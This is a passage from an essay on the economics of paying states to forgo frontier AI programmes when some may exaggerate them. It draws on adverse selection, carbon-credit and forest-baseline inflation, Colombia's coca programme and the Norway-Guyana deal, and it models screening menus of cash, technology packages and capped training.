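The most obviously wrong figure about the UAE came from TRG Datacenters, a company in Texas. In August 2025 The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025) reported that the company's ranking credited the UAE with more than 188,000 AI chips and 6,400 MW of power. That is 34 kilowatts per chip, about ten times what Humain's plans imply. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives Saudi Arabia 54,000 chips and 2,400 MW, or about 44 kilowatts per chip. The power totals probably include unbuilt sites, such as the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where builders had started clearing land two months earlier. The error may have been careless, but a newspaper reported the figure as something the UAE already had, without any Emirati official having to say anything untrue.

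Claims about China matter more, because both superpowers would have to join any serious agreement. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States and China are yet racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first. American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

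Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think that some of these actors believe the story and that others may be deliberately inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare to earlier interest groups that had inside information and exaggerated foreign dangers. Officials have also promoted the idea of a race. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, have cited the risk of falling behind.

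The evidence that a race story exists is stronger than the evidence that anyone is exaggerating it deliberately. Rendall and colleagues show who benefits from the story, but say only that some "may be" inflating the threat on purpose. China's public behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what it is doing in private. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, notes that only three of its 86 sites are Chinese, because open sources cannot verify more. Whether outsiders say that China is racing or that it is not, they are relying partly on gaps in the public evidence.

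Exaggerating China's progress can support different requests. A company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation can argue that America will otherwise lose. An official who wants stricter export controls can argue that the lead is shrinking. A company that wants to sell more chips to China can use the same supposed progress to argue that controls have failed and only lost it customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* helps check that last argument by estimating that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The estimate covers only one Chinese supplier, and Chinese developers also use imported chips, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese chipmakers have nearly caught up.

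If Washington ever offered to pay China for restraint, American exaggeration of China's AI programme could raise the price even if China didn't bluff, much as American suspicion about Kumchang-ri did for North Korea. Rendall and colleagues fear a worse outcome, in which talk of a race persuades China to start one and the exaggerated programme becomes serious.

### What would count as evidence?

To show that a state had exaggerated for payment, an investigator would need to establish that its claim was false or insincere when made, that the government knew this, and that the claim was connected to a benefit for holding back. A missed deadline does not prove any of these things.

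Internal documents would be the best evidence of exaggeration, for example a ministry's private forecast of 200 MW for a site that its diplomats were describing as 2 GW. Timing could also be evidence, if a government announced a frontier project soon after somebody offered to pay for restraint, issued no tenders and hired nobody, then lost interest once the offer lapsed. Satellite images could expose a false claim that a site was already operating, but not an insincere plan to build one. A demand for compensation far above the project's likely value would suggest an inflated price, as North Korea's demand over its missile exports did, even if the project was real.

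No public evidence of this kind has emerged for any national AI programme. This is only mildly reassuring, because no one has yet offered to pay for restraint, and states have had nothing to gain by pretending to have a frontier programme to sell.

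## What does exaggeration do to a scheme that pays for restraint?

If a payer did make an offer, bluffers could accept it as easily as serious states could. In the numerical example, a state is equally likely to be either type. Restraint by a serious state costs that state 10 and is worth 16 to the payer, while restraint by a bluffer costs the bluffer 1 and is worth nothing to the payer.

### One price for everyone

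Suppose the payer cannot tell them apart and has to name a single price. At 10 both kinds of state accept, so the payer always spends 10 and has only an even chance of getting anything for it:

½ × 16 − 10 = −2

A higher price makes the loss bigger. At a lower price the serious state refuses, so any offer between 1 and 10 attracts only bluffers. The payer therefore does best to offer nothing, and the serious state carries on with its programme, although both sides would have preferred a deal.

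A serious state's restraint is worth 16 to the payer, so at a price of 10 the payer breaks even when 62.5% of claimants are serious (10/16). More generally, the payer can avoid a loss only if the share of serious claimants is at least the serious state's reservation price divided by the value of its restraint to the payer.

Economists call this adverse selection, because the offer attracts the states from which the payer gains least. George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars as his example. Buyers can't tell which cars are good, though sellers can, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars keep them rather than sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and buyers offer less again. Here the restraint of an average claimant is worth 8 to the payer. The serious state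 will not sell for 8, so it withdraws and only the bluffer is left.

Imitation can also ruin a scheme that starts out sound. Suppose the payer offers 10 to each of eight states with serious programmes and, after paying, gains 6 from each, or 48 in total. Other governments notice the payments and announce programmes of their own, and the payer loses 10 on each bluffer it pays. After four bluffers it is still 8 ahead, but a fifth leaves it with a loss of 2. A reputation for refusing doubtful claims might deter some bluffers. Congressman Gilman worried about this kind of imitation after the food deal over North Korea's empty tunnels.

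### Overpaying for real restraint

A payer can overpay even if no state is bluffing. Suppose every state is serious about its programme, but half would stop for 10 and half only for 12, and each stopped programme is worth 16 to the payer. If the payer offers 12 to everyone, it gains 4 each time. If it offers 10, it gains 6 half the time, or 3 on average. So it offers 12, and the states that would have settled for 10 receive an extra 2 because the payer can't tell which states they are. This extra is called an information rent. It is the mildest of the harms, since real programmes stop and the extra money only changes hands. But a budget of 120 stops ten programmes at 12 each, instead of twelve at 10 each.

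Carbon markets have produced much larger rents. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with about 12,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave factories in developing countries a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. They could sell these credits to polluters in rich countries. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all* reports that destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. Nineteen HFC-23 projects earned over 540 million credits, about a third of all CDM credits issued.

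Michael Wara, a Stanford University researcher and early critic, told Marketplace in *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) that rich countries had spent billions of dollars on these credits, although the equipment cost only about $2 million per factory. At that price, equipping all nineteen projects would have cost about $40 million, plus running costs. The factories did destroy the gas, but buyers paid the market price for credits that cost very little to produce.

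### Producing more in order to stop

A price that high also gave factories a reason to produce more waste gas. Wara calculated that in some years they earned more than twice as much from credits as from the refrigerant.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits than in periods when they could. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, one factory stopped making refrigerant when it could earn no more credits and started again when it could. Munnings, Leard and Bento found that some factories had raised their output in 2001–2004, the years that determined their baselines, and later received too many credits. Other factories received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out in total. A payer could not count on that happening, however, and the factories had still responded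 to the incentive.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) covers chemical plants in Russia that earned credits under Joint Implementation, a sister scheme. In 2011 three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels (summarised in Carbon Pulse, *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*). Since the plants could destroy the extra gas, most of the damage came from the credits, which let buyers elsewhere emit more in exchange for cuts that were not real.

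A payer could create the same incentive with chips. Suppose a state loses 3 on every computing cluster it buys and later resells, and the payer offers 4 for each cluster a state gives up. The state makes 1 on every cluster, so it should buy as many as it can, even if it had no interest in frontier AI before. If the talks then collapse, the state still owns the clusters, so the payer's offer would have moved a bluffer closer to being a serious state.

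Expansion can begin before anyone has agreed to pay. On 16 May 2014, during peace talks, the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas announced a future programme to help poor communities switch from growing coca, the raw material of cocaine, to legal crops. Colombia's coca crop grew from 48,000 hectares in 2013 to 171,000 in 2017, a record at the time.

Mejía, Prem and Vargas (2019), in *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops*, tested whether the announcement was responsible. They compared municipalities by how well coca grows there and by their chance of qualifying for help, estimated only from what farmers could have known in May 2014. Before the announcement, coca planting followed similar trends in these municipalities. Afterwards, municipalities whose land was one standard deviation better than average for coca roughly doubled the area they planted. Planting also rose faster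 where farmers had a better chance of receiving help.

Many people in Colombia and Washington blamed the rise on the government's 2015 decision to stop spraying coca from the air. Mejía and colleagues found that neither the end of spraying nor pressure from the FARC explained their results. Their method is better at showing that the announcement mattered than at showing how much of the national increase it caused. Juan Manuel Santos, president at the time, later admitted that the announcement had been a "perverse stimulus".

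His negotiators had seen the danger, and for the rest of the talks they opposed cash payments to individual farmers. The final agreement of 2016 did not mention any. But the programme that began in 2017 paid cash, so farmers who had planted coca in the hope of a payment turned out to be right. A rule that counted only coca planted before the announcement would have removed much of the incentive to plant more, if farmers had believed it. Planting rose much less where there were national parks and other protected areas, which Mejía and colleagues take as a sign that state presence and monitoring help.

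### Predicting a worse future

Many forest schemes are known as REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. They pay for the difference between the forest that disappears and a baseline, which is a forecast of how much would have disappeared without the scheme. A forest owner or project developer can therefore earn more by forecasting a greater loss, without cutting down or planting any trees.

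In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) examined 27 REDD+ projects in six countries. For each site, they combined similar unprotected areas into a comparison and measured how much forest those areas later lost. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines to be compared. These were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the team estimated that only 5.5 million, or 6.2%, would represent real cuts in emissions. At $5 a credit, a buyer would have paid about $80 for each tonne actually saved.

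Exaggeration is only one possible reason the baselines were too high. West and colleagues suggest that some developers may have inflated them to sell more credits, but others may have made honest forecasts from alarming past trends. The rules also fixed each baseline for ten years, so it could become outdated. The figures cannot show how much each of these contributed.

The certifier, Verra, hosts a review, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, which calls the study's conclusions "patently unreliable". But *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, by Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and also found exaggeration. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Some people in the industry had argued that the evaluators' satellite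 data missed deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues checked this inside the projects and found that the independent data showed more deforestation than the projects' own maps.

They found that the error came partly from the choice of comparison areas. One project in Peru used a comparison forest that took 13.8 hours to reach on average, while its own took 25.5 hours. Loggers and farmers were much less likely to reach the project's forest, so most of it was never in danger. According to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, nine projects that issued large numbers of credits accounted for much of the excess. A scheme that pays for each claimed tonne will tend to pay the most to whoever exaggerates most.

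### Guyana names its price

An agreement between Norway and Guyana comes closer to a restraint payment, because one government paid another. In 2007 Guyana's president, Bharrat Jagdeo, offered to protect his country's rainforest in return for help. Mongabay's *Guyana's forests offered as massive carbon offset* (2007) quotes him as saying, "I'm not a mercenary, this is not blackmail".

A year later he named a figure of $580 million a year. Stabroek News' *Intact forests could be worth US$580M yearly* (2008) reported that this was the most likely value in a study the consultants McKinsey did for his government, which estimated what Guyana could earn by exploiting its forest. The figure assumed that Guyana would clear about 4% of the forest annually. In effect this was a claim about Guyana's reservation price. The study presented the scenario as hypothetical, but the government repeated the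 $580 million in *A Low-Carbon Development Strategy* (2010). The Rainforest Foundation UK, a campaign group, called the scenario wildly inflated and put actual deforestation at between 0.1% and 0.3% a year, as Kaieteur News (2010) reported. Even that turned out to be too high, since the average over the previous twenty years was 0.022%.

Norway did not accept the 4%. In the *Memorandum of Understanding* between Guyana and Norway (2009) and its accompanying note, the two governments set a provisional baseline of 0.45% a year. This was halfway between an estimate for Guyana (0.3%) and the average for developing countries that were losing tropical forest (0.6%). Norway would pay up to $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide saved, counting 367 tonnes for each hectare. In the first reporting period Guyana lost 0.056% of its forest. For 15 million hectares, the formula gives a maximum payment of

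(0.45% − 0.056%) × 15,000,000 × 367 × $5 ≈ $108 million

before any deduction for damage to the forest that was still standing. The result depends almost entirely on the baseline.

| Baseline | Where it comes from | Maximum payment for a year with 0.056% deforestation |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | McKinsey's scenario of 2008 | About $1.1 billion |
| 0.45% | The agreement of 2009 | $108 million |
| 0.275% | The revision of 2011 | $60 million |
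| 0.022% | Guyana's average over twenty years | Nothing |

Norway limited its exposure by capping its total contribution at $250 million, and it does not seem to have been fooled by the high baseline. The agreement openly aimed to reward countries that had cut down little forest for not starting, and Guyana would have earned nothing for that under a baseline equal to its past deforestation rate. But *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022) argues that the high baseline all but guaranteed success on paper and allowed Norway to claim that it had helped prevent more emissions. A payer that wants to announce success has little reason to question an inflated baseline. A government that had just signed a historic AI agreement might also prefer not to find out that the other side had no programme.

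### Paying again

Restraint can end when payments end. *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (2019) found that Guyana lost more trees after the payment period ended in 2015, though Guyana disputed this, according to Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019). A payer may be content to pay each year for another year of restraint, but it has a problem if a state sells the same restraint twice or finds something new to threaten. North Korea bargained first over its reactors, then over access to a tunnel and the end of its missile exports.

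A payer may refuse a deal with a serious state that would never make further demands, because other states have broken their bargains. If the payer in the example is sure that the serious state will return for another 10, the total is 20, more than the 16 the restraint is worth, and the payer should refuse at the start. It should also refuse if it thinks a second demand is more than 60% likely, since the expected cost is then above 16.

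### When a rival believes the claim

Governments other than the payer also hear the exaggeration. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly exaggerated how many of these missiles it had. In 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he later compared Soviet missile production to making sausages. The Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers that could reach the United States. Khrushchev wanted Western concessions over Berlin, and he hoped that missiles, or the belief in them, would let him spend less on his army.

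Many Americans believed Khrushchev's boasts. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that a "missile gap" favoured the Soviet Union, and in 1961 he sped up the production of missiles for submarines and underground silos. That September, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The expansion continued anyway, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and held a superiority that Khrushchev's boasts had helped to create.

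His claims were not the only cause. The United States had begun developing these missiles before he made most of them, and the air force and members of Congress had their own reasons to want more. Kennedy also went on building after he knew that the gap was false, which suggests that exposing an exaggeration does not necessarily stop the response to it. If a government inflated its AI programme to get a better price, a rival might expand its own programme and keep the larger budget after the truth came out. The payer would then have paid one state for restraint that might be imaginary and provoked another to develop more AI.

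### Can a wasteful scheme be worth its cost?

A scheme can be worth running even if some of the money is wasted. The payer in the example needs 62.5% of claimants to be serious to break even, because it pays 10 to stop a programme and values stopping it at 16. If it valued that at 100, it would break even with just 10%. Someone who thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe may well put the value that high, and would then accept paying many bluffers to stop one dangerous programme. This is the best argument for paying despite exaggeration, but a payer known to value restraint at 100 will have trouble persuading a serious state to settle for 10.

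Payers can also repair bad rules. In 2011 Norway and Guyana lowered the baseline from 0.45% to about 0.275%. Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011) reports that they also made payments shrink once deforestation passed 0.056% a year and stop at 0.1%. These limits mattered more than the new baseline. Under the original formula, Guyana could have let deforestation rise to 0.3% and still qualified for $41 million, but under the revised rules it would get nothing at that rate.

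The scheme seems to have worked, at least for a while. *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* compared Guyana with a combination of similar countries that had no such agreement. It estimated that the programme cut tree loss by 35% between 2010 and 2015, which avoided 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Norway had paid about $125 million by 2016, according to the Center for Global Development's *Guyana's Forest Preservation Agreement* (2018), or nearly $10 per tonne. If the whole $250 million counts, the price was nearly $20 per tonne. These prices are two to four times the $5 in the agreement, so Norway overpaid against an inflated baseline, but it probably still got good value because both are well below many estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide.

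*The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* gives a less favourable assessment and finds no clear relationship between the payments and the rate of deforestation. It also notes that Norway paid the rest of the $250 million in 2019, although Guyana's deforestation rate had exceeded 0.056% in several years. A state that knows this history may doubt that a payer will enforce its limits.

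Other cases suggest that a scheme's rules matter more than the idea of paying for restraint. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (*Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, 2022) found that the emissions avoided by Indonesia's moratorium, valued at $5 a tonne, were worth far more than the payment Norway proposed. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, 2015) judged that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits were unlikely to represent real cuts, but projects that reduced nitrous oxide from nitric acid production did well overall.

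Repairs tend to come late. The CDM's board suspended its rules for HFC-23 in 2010, as Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported, and adopted stricter ones in November 2011, years after Wara's criticism. The Environmental Investigation Agency was not satisfied with a proposal to cut the allowable credits by two-thirds, and argued in Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* (2011) that crediting should end altogether because it was obstructing a cheaper international agreement on this family of gases. Factories that earn money from a problem have a reason to oppose a rule that would forbid it. States paid for AI restraint might resist a binding treaty for the same reason.

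### How much of this applies to AI?

A payer for AI restraint would face the same basic difficulty, because it would also have to compare what a state does with what the state would otherwise have done. As with waste gas, a state can acquire more chips in order to be paid for giving them up. Announcing payments early would be as risky as it was in Colombia, since governments could start buying chips before the payer had settled its rules.

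AI capacity is much harder to expand than a coca field, however. A large data centre takes years and billions of dollars to build, and states that depend on American chips need Washington's permission to equip one. The payer may therefore be able to block an expansion that it does not want to buy out. But a state that fails to get its payment can use the data centre for ordinary commercial work, which reduces the money it risks, whereas nobody wants surplus HFC-23.

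Mistakes would also have different consequences in an AI scheme. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a forest scheme that pays for ten false tonnes can still do some good if the eleventh is real. If only two or three states could build the most dangerous AI systems, a scheme that paid a dozen bluffers and missed one of those states would fail at its main task. Factories could destroy the extra gas they had made, but a state that trained powerful models to raise its payment could keep hidden copies after the deal.

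Researchers discovered the inflated forest baselines by comparing many projects with similar forest outside them. Such a comparison would be harder for AI, because few countries have similar enough programmes and all of those countries might be in the scheme. A payer could overpay for years without finding out, and so have no reason to repair the rules.

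## Can a choice of offers make states reveal how serious they are?

A payer that names a single price pays bluffers as much as serious states, and in the running example it does best to offer nothing. It could instead make two offers and let each state choose. If serious states and bluffers want different things, the payer can tell them apart by what they choose. Economists call this screening, and companies often use it on customers they know little about.

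### How companies sort their customers

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied a market in which customers know how likely they are to have an accident and insurers do not. Insurers can't find out by asking, because everyone would claim to be a low risk. But they can offer two policies, one that covers the whole loss at a high premium and a cheaper one with a deductible, the part of any loss that the customer bears. High-risk customers mind the deductible more, so they pay for full cover, while low-risk customers take the cheaper policy.

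The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the work behind Stiglitz's Nobel prize, notes that the deductible is only just large enough to put high-risk customers off that policy. Low-risk customers still go without some cover they would have liked to buy.

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) showed that sellers can sort customers in a similar way by offering versions of different quality. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company can make a product of any quality q at a cost of q²/2. Casual customers value each unit of quality at 2, keen customers value it at 3, and there are equally many of each. If the company could tell them apart, it would sell quality 2 to a casual customer for 4 and quality 3 to a keen one for 9. But if it offers both versions to everyone at those prices, the keen customer buys the basic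 one, which is worth 6 to him and sells for 4. To sell him the better version, the company has to cut its price to 7.

The company can earn more by lowering the quality of the basic version. If the basic version has quality 1 and a price of 2, the keen customer would gain only 1 from buying it, so the company can charge him 8 for the better version. Its profit from each pair of customers rises from 4.5 to 5. The keen customer still gains 1, which is his information rent.

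A menu of offers must meet two kinds of condition, which *Theory of incentives* (Bourlès, 2023) illustrates with a seller who has two types of bottle. The participation constraint requires that each customer do at least as well by accepting the offer meant for him as by walking away. The incentive constraint requires that he like that offer at least as much as the one meant for someone else. In the example, the casual customer has only just enough reason to buy, and the keen one only just prefers the better bottle.

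Both menus also rely on customers differing in how much they will pay for the same change in terms. A high-risk customer will pay more than a low-risk one to remove the same deductible, and a keen customer will pay more than a less keen one for the same improvement in quality. Economists call this the single-crossing condition. If all customers would pay the same amount for each change, no menu could sort them.

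### Why not pay more for deeper restraint?

The most natural menu for AI would have the payer offer a little for light restraint, such as letting inspectors test models before release, and much more for ending all large training runs. Suppose light restraint costs a serious state 4 and deep restraint costs it 10. Either costs a bluffer 1, because it has to admit inspectors but has no large training runs to give up. If the payer offers 4 for light restraint and 10 for deep, a serious state breaks even on both. A bluffer gains 3 from the light offer and 9 from the deep one, so it chooses the deep one.

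Different prices would not solve this, because a payer can't use money alone to get serious states to accept deeper restraint than bluffers do. The payer must add at least 6 to persuade a serious state to move from light restraint to deep, but adding any amount persuades the bluffer to move too. Mussa and Rosen prove the equivalent result for shops, where a seller can never get a keen customer to buy lower quality than a casual one.

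The payer can get serious states to choose light restraint and bluffers to choose deep restraint, for example by offering 4 for light and 5 for deep. It then knows which states are bluffing, but it has bought only light restraint from the serious states and has paid the bluffers extra for an empty promise. It would save money by dropping the deep offer and paying every state 4.

### Technology or cash

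A useful menu of offers has to include something that serious states value more than bluffers do, such as, perhaps, payment in kind. Suppose the payer offers a choice between 3 in cash and a technology package that costs the payer 10. The package is worth 10 to a serious state, but only 3 to a bluffer, which lacks the engineers and electricity to make much use of it. A state must accept the same restraint whichever it chooses.

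| Gain after subtracting the reservation price | Technology | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Serious state | 10 − 10 = 0 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Bluffer | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The serious state takes the technology. The bluffer is indifferent, so a shade more cash would settle the matter. With equal chances of meeting either kind, the payer expects

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The payer would lose 2 on average if it offered a single price of 10, and would gain 3 if it could identify bluffers. The bluffer is paid 3 for restraint it would have agreed to for 1, and the extra 2 is its information rent.

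The payer offers cash as well as the technology because cash is a cheaper way to satisfy bluffers. If the payer offered only the technology, a bluffer would take it, since it is worth 3 to the bluffer and restraint costs it 1. The payer would then spend 10 on every claimant, as before.

The menu also makes the payer less vulnerable to imitators. With the menu, the payer breaks even when a third of claimants are serious, compared with 62.5% under the single price. The gain from eight serious states now covers the losses on sixteen bluffers instead of four.

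#### When the menu fails

The result depends heavily on how much the package is worth to a bluffer. If it is worth v, the payer has to offer v in cash to keep the bluffer from choosing the package, and the payer's expected gain is 3 − v/2.

| Value of the package to a bluffer | Cash the payer must offer | Bluffer's rent | Payer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | None | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
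| 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | −2 |

If a bluffer values the package at less than 1, the package alone reveals which states are serious, because a bluffer would rather walk away than accept inspectors in return for something it can't use. If a bluffer values it at more than 6, the payer should withdraw the menu. Even a bluffer with no engineers would value the package at 7 if it could resell it for that much, so the payer has to make sure the technology is hard to resell.

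A serious state must also value the package at roughly what it costs the payer. If it valued the package at only 8, the payer would have to add 2 in cash, bringing the cost to 12. The bluffer would then value the package at 5 and want 5 to turn it down. The payer would expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, so even modest waste can make the scheme not worth offering. But spending more can be worthwhile if it makes the package less useful to bluffers. If a redesign raised the cost from 10 to 11 but cut the bluffer's value to just under 1, the payer could drop the cash offer and expect 2.5.

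Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that each customer buys only one policy, which they themselves called "an objectionable assumption". States could break the equivalent rule by taking cash from one payer and technology from another. To detect this, payers would need to compare records, which might be difficult if they were rivals such as the United States and China.

The payer's own promise is also a problem, because once a state has chosen the cash, the payer knows it is a bluffer and has no reason to pay. A bluffer that expects not to be paid will choose the technology instead, and the menu will no longer separate bluffers from serious states. So the payer has to commit to paying states it knows are giving up nothing, which would be hard to defend in a legislature. Calling the cash a membership grant might help, and would also spare governments the embarrassment of choosing the bluffer's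 option in public.

#### Capable states that are only bluffing

The example assumes that bluffers are bad at AI. But a state may have excellent engineers and plenty of electricity and still have no intention of building frontier models. Japan and Italy were probably in this position with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Such a state would accept restraint for 1, but it values the package at 10 and chooses the technology, as the serious states do. The payer loses 10 on that state.

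Suppose half of all claimants are serious, a quarter are capable bluffers and a quarter are incapable ones. The payer now expects

0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.25

The technology menu fails when more than three-sevenths of the bluffers can use AI. I think this is its most serious weakness, because the menu tests whether a state can use AI but gives little evidence of whether the state would have built it.

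### What could go into the package?

Supervised computing would mean time on advanced chips that the payer or an inspectorate can monitor, with large training runs forbidden. A state with its own researchers could use it at once, while a bluffer without them could still rent the capacity to others, as the Gulf states plan to do with much of theirs. To keep the offer from being worth much to a bluffer, the supplier would have to restrict use to the recipient's own institutions and check who was logging in.

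Access to finished models separates states less well, because hospitals, banks and schools can use a model in a country with no AI researchers. Dennis and colleagues point out that using AI still takes computing hardware and reliable internet access, so poorer countries may benefit less. But this difference would sort states by wealth, which is a poor guide to their ambitions. Dennis and colleagues also note that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.1 were already available in most countries, and a payer can't reward a state with something it can already buy.

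A different advantage of access is that it may cost the payer very little. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, observes that one person's use of a frontier model does not interfere with another's, so sharing it is effectively free. Running a model for millions of users does take chips, so suppose access costs the payer 2 and is worth 10 to a serious state and 7 to a bluffer. Paying the bluffer 7 in cash to refuse access would cost more than providing it. The payer should instead give access to every state that accepts restraint, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 16 − 2 = 6. Screening is worthwhile only when the package costs the payer more than it is worth to a bluffer. *When Are Single-Contract Menus Profit-Maximizing?* (Sandmann 2023) works out more general conditions under which a seller should make one offer instead of several.

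This would be an excellent bargain if a serious state valued access at 10. But a government that wants its own frontier AI for independence may place a much lower value on a service that a foreign company can switch off.

A capped programme would let a state keep training models below an agreed limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow small training runs, though as a general rule and not as a reward. Permission to train is worth a lot to a state with a research team and almost nothing to a state without one, and nobody can resell it. It may also help distinguish capable states that intend to train large models from those that don't, since a government with no interest in training them has little use for the permission.

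Suppose the cap lets a serious state keep 6 of the 10 that its programme is worth. The state then needs only 4 in cash. A bluffer will also take the 4, but the payer loses 4 on it instead of 10. If the payer gains V from a serious state's capped restraint, its expected gain is 0.5V − 4, which is positive when V is above 8. The payer valued a complete stop at 16, so the deal is worth making if the cap gives it more than half of that benefit. That depends on how dangerous models below the limit are and how quickly a team that has stayed together could exceed the limit.

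Seats in a joint project would give a state's scientists a part in building advanced AI under shared control. If the project set its own entry standard, a serious state would have qualified people to send, while a bluffer would struggle to fill its seats, which would be useful evidence that it had exaggerated. But governments also like the prestige of membership, and a bluffer could enjoy that as much as a serious state. A project that appointed scientists by national quota would lose most of its ability to distinguish serious states from bluffers.

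### Does the technology make the recipient more dangerous?

The engineers and power stations that make a package valuable to a serious state also help that state to misuse it. Suppose handing over the package causes the payer an expected harm of h, perhaps because the state may later leave the agreement with the skills it has gained. The payer's expected gain falls to 1.5 − h/2, which reaches zero when h is 3. A harm of 3 is less than a fifth of what the payer gains from the state's restraint, so even a fairly small risk would make the deal not worth offering.

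The payer can reduce the risk by choosing benefits that have little to do with frontier training, such as medical software or help running an electricity grid, but bluffers can use those too. The payer can also keep the power to cut off computing or model access, though this makes the offer worth less to a state that already doubts the payer's word.

How much harm a transfer does may depend on how close it brings the recipient to the leader. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Under those conditions, a gift that closed the gap could create a new danger. The paper contrasts this with a highly adversarial rivalry, so the same caution may not apply there.

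Rivals also learn from what a state chooses from the menu. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study how states balance safety against speed when they are unsure of each other's capabilities. They explain that a state that overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up the race. A menu that exposed a bluffer could therefore calm a rival that had believed the bluff. A serious state that took the technology would confirm its rival's suspicions, but it would also have agreed to stop.

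Nuclear history does not settle how large these risks are. Under the NPT, states that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the arrangements built around the IAEA have done more harm than good, even though most scholars and policymakers want some system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

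### Why sharing can work where cash fails

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) gives a reason other than screening to share technology. In their model, two states compete over several periods to develop a technology that benefits whoever has it but creates risks for both. The state that is behind can agree not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. No outside authority enforces the pact, but each side keeps to it because the other would otherwise go back to racing.

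Cash can fail because the lagging state stops advancing while the leader continues, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The same commitment problem prevented the earlier two-year deal. A state with a programme worth 10 turned down 6 a year because the payer would offer only 2 in the second year, making the total 8.

Suppose the payer instead shares discoveries worth 6 in the first year, and these keep the state's engineers up to date. The state would then still lose 5 by holding back in the second year, so the payer would still have to provide at least 5 to prevent a race. The state can expect at least 11 in total, so it accepts.

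So the shared technology does some good because it keeps the recipient strong enough to resume its programme. The advantage of cash, by contrast, is that if the deal does hold, the gap widens and a new race becomes less likely.

#### The size of the gap

Stafford and Trager find that when technological leadership is very valuable, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. To see why, suppose the laggard has a probability p of winning the race. Winning would be worth 40 to the laggard, and the leader would lose 40 if the laggard won. The laggard also gains 2 in ordinary benefits from its research, so it will race however far behind it is. Shared discoveries would be worth 12 to the laggard, but the leader would lose an advantage worth 6.

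The laggard accepts rather than trying to win if 12 is at least 2 + 40p, so its chance of winning, p, must be 25% or less. The leader shares only if its expected loss from a race, 40p, is at least 6, so p must be 15% or more. They can therefore make a deal only when p is between 15% and 25%, which excludes both closer and more distant rivals.

These limits give a weak state a reason to exaggerate. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning expects 6 from racing, but it gets discoveries worth 12 if the leader believes its chance is 15%. The leader then spends 6 to avoid an expected loss of only 4.

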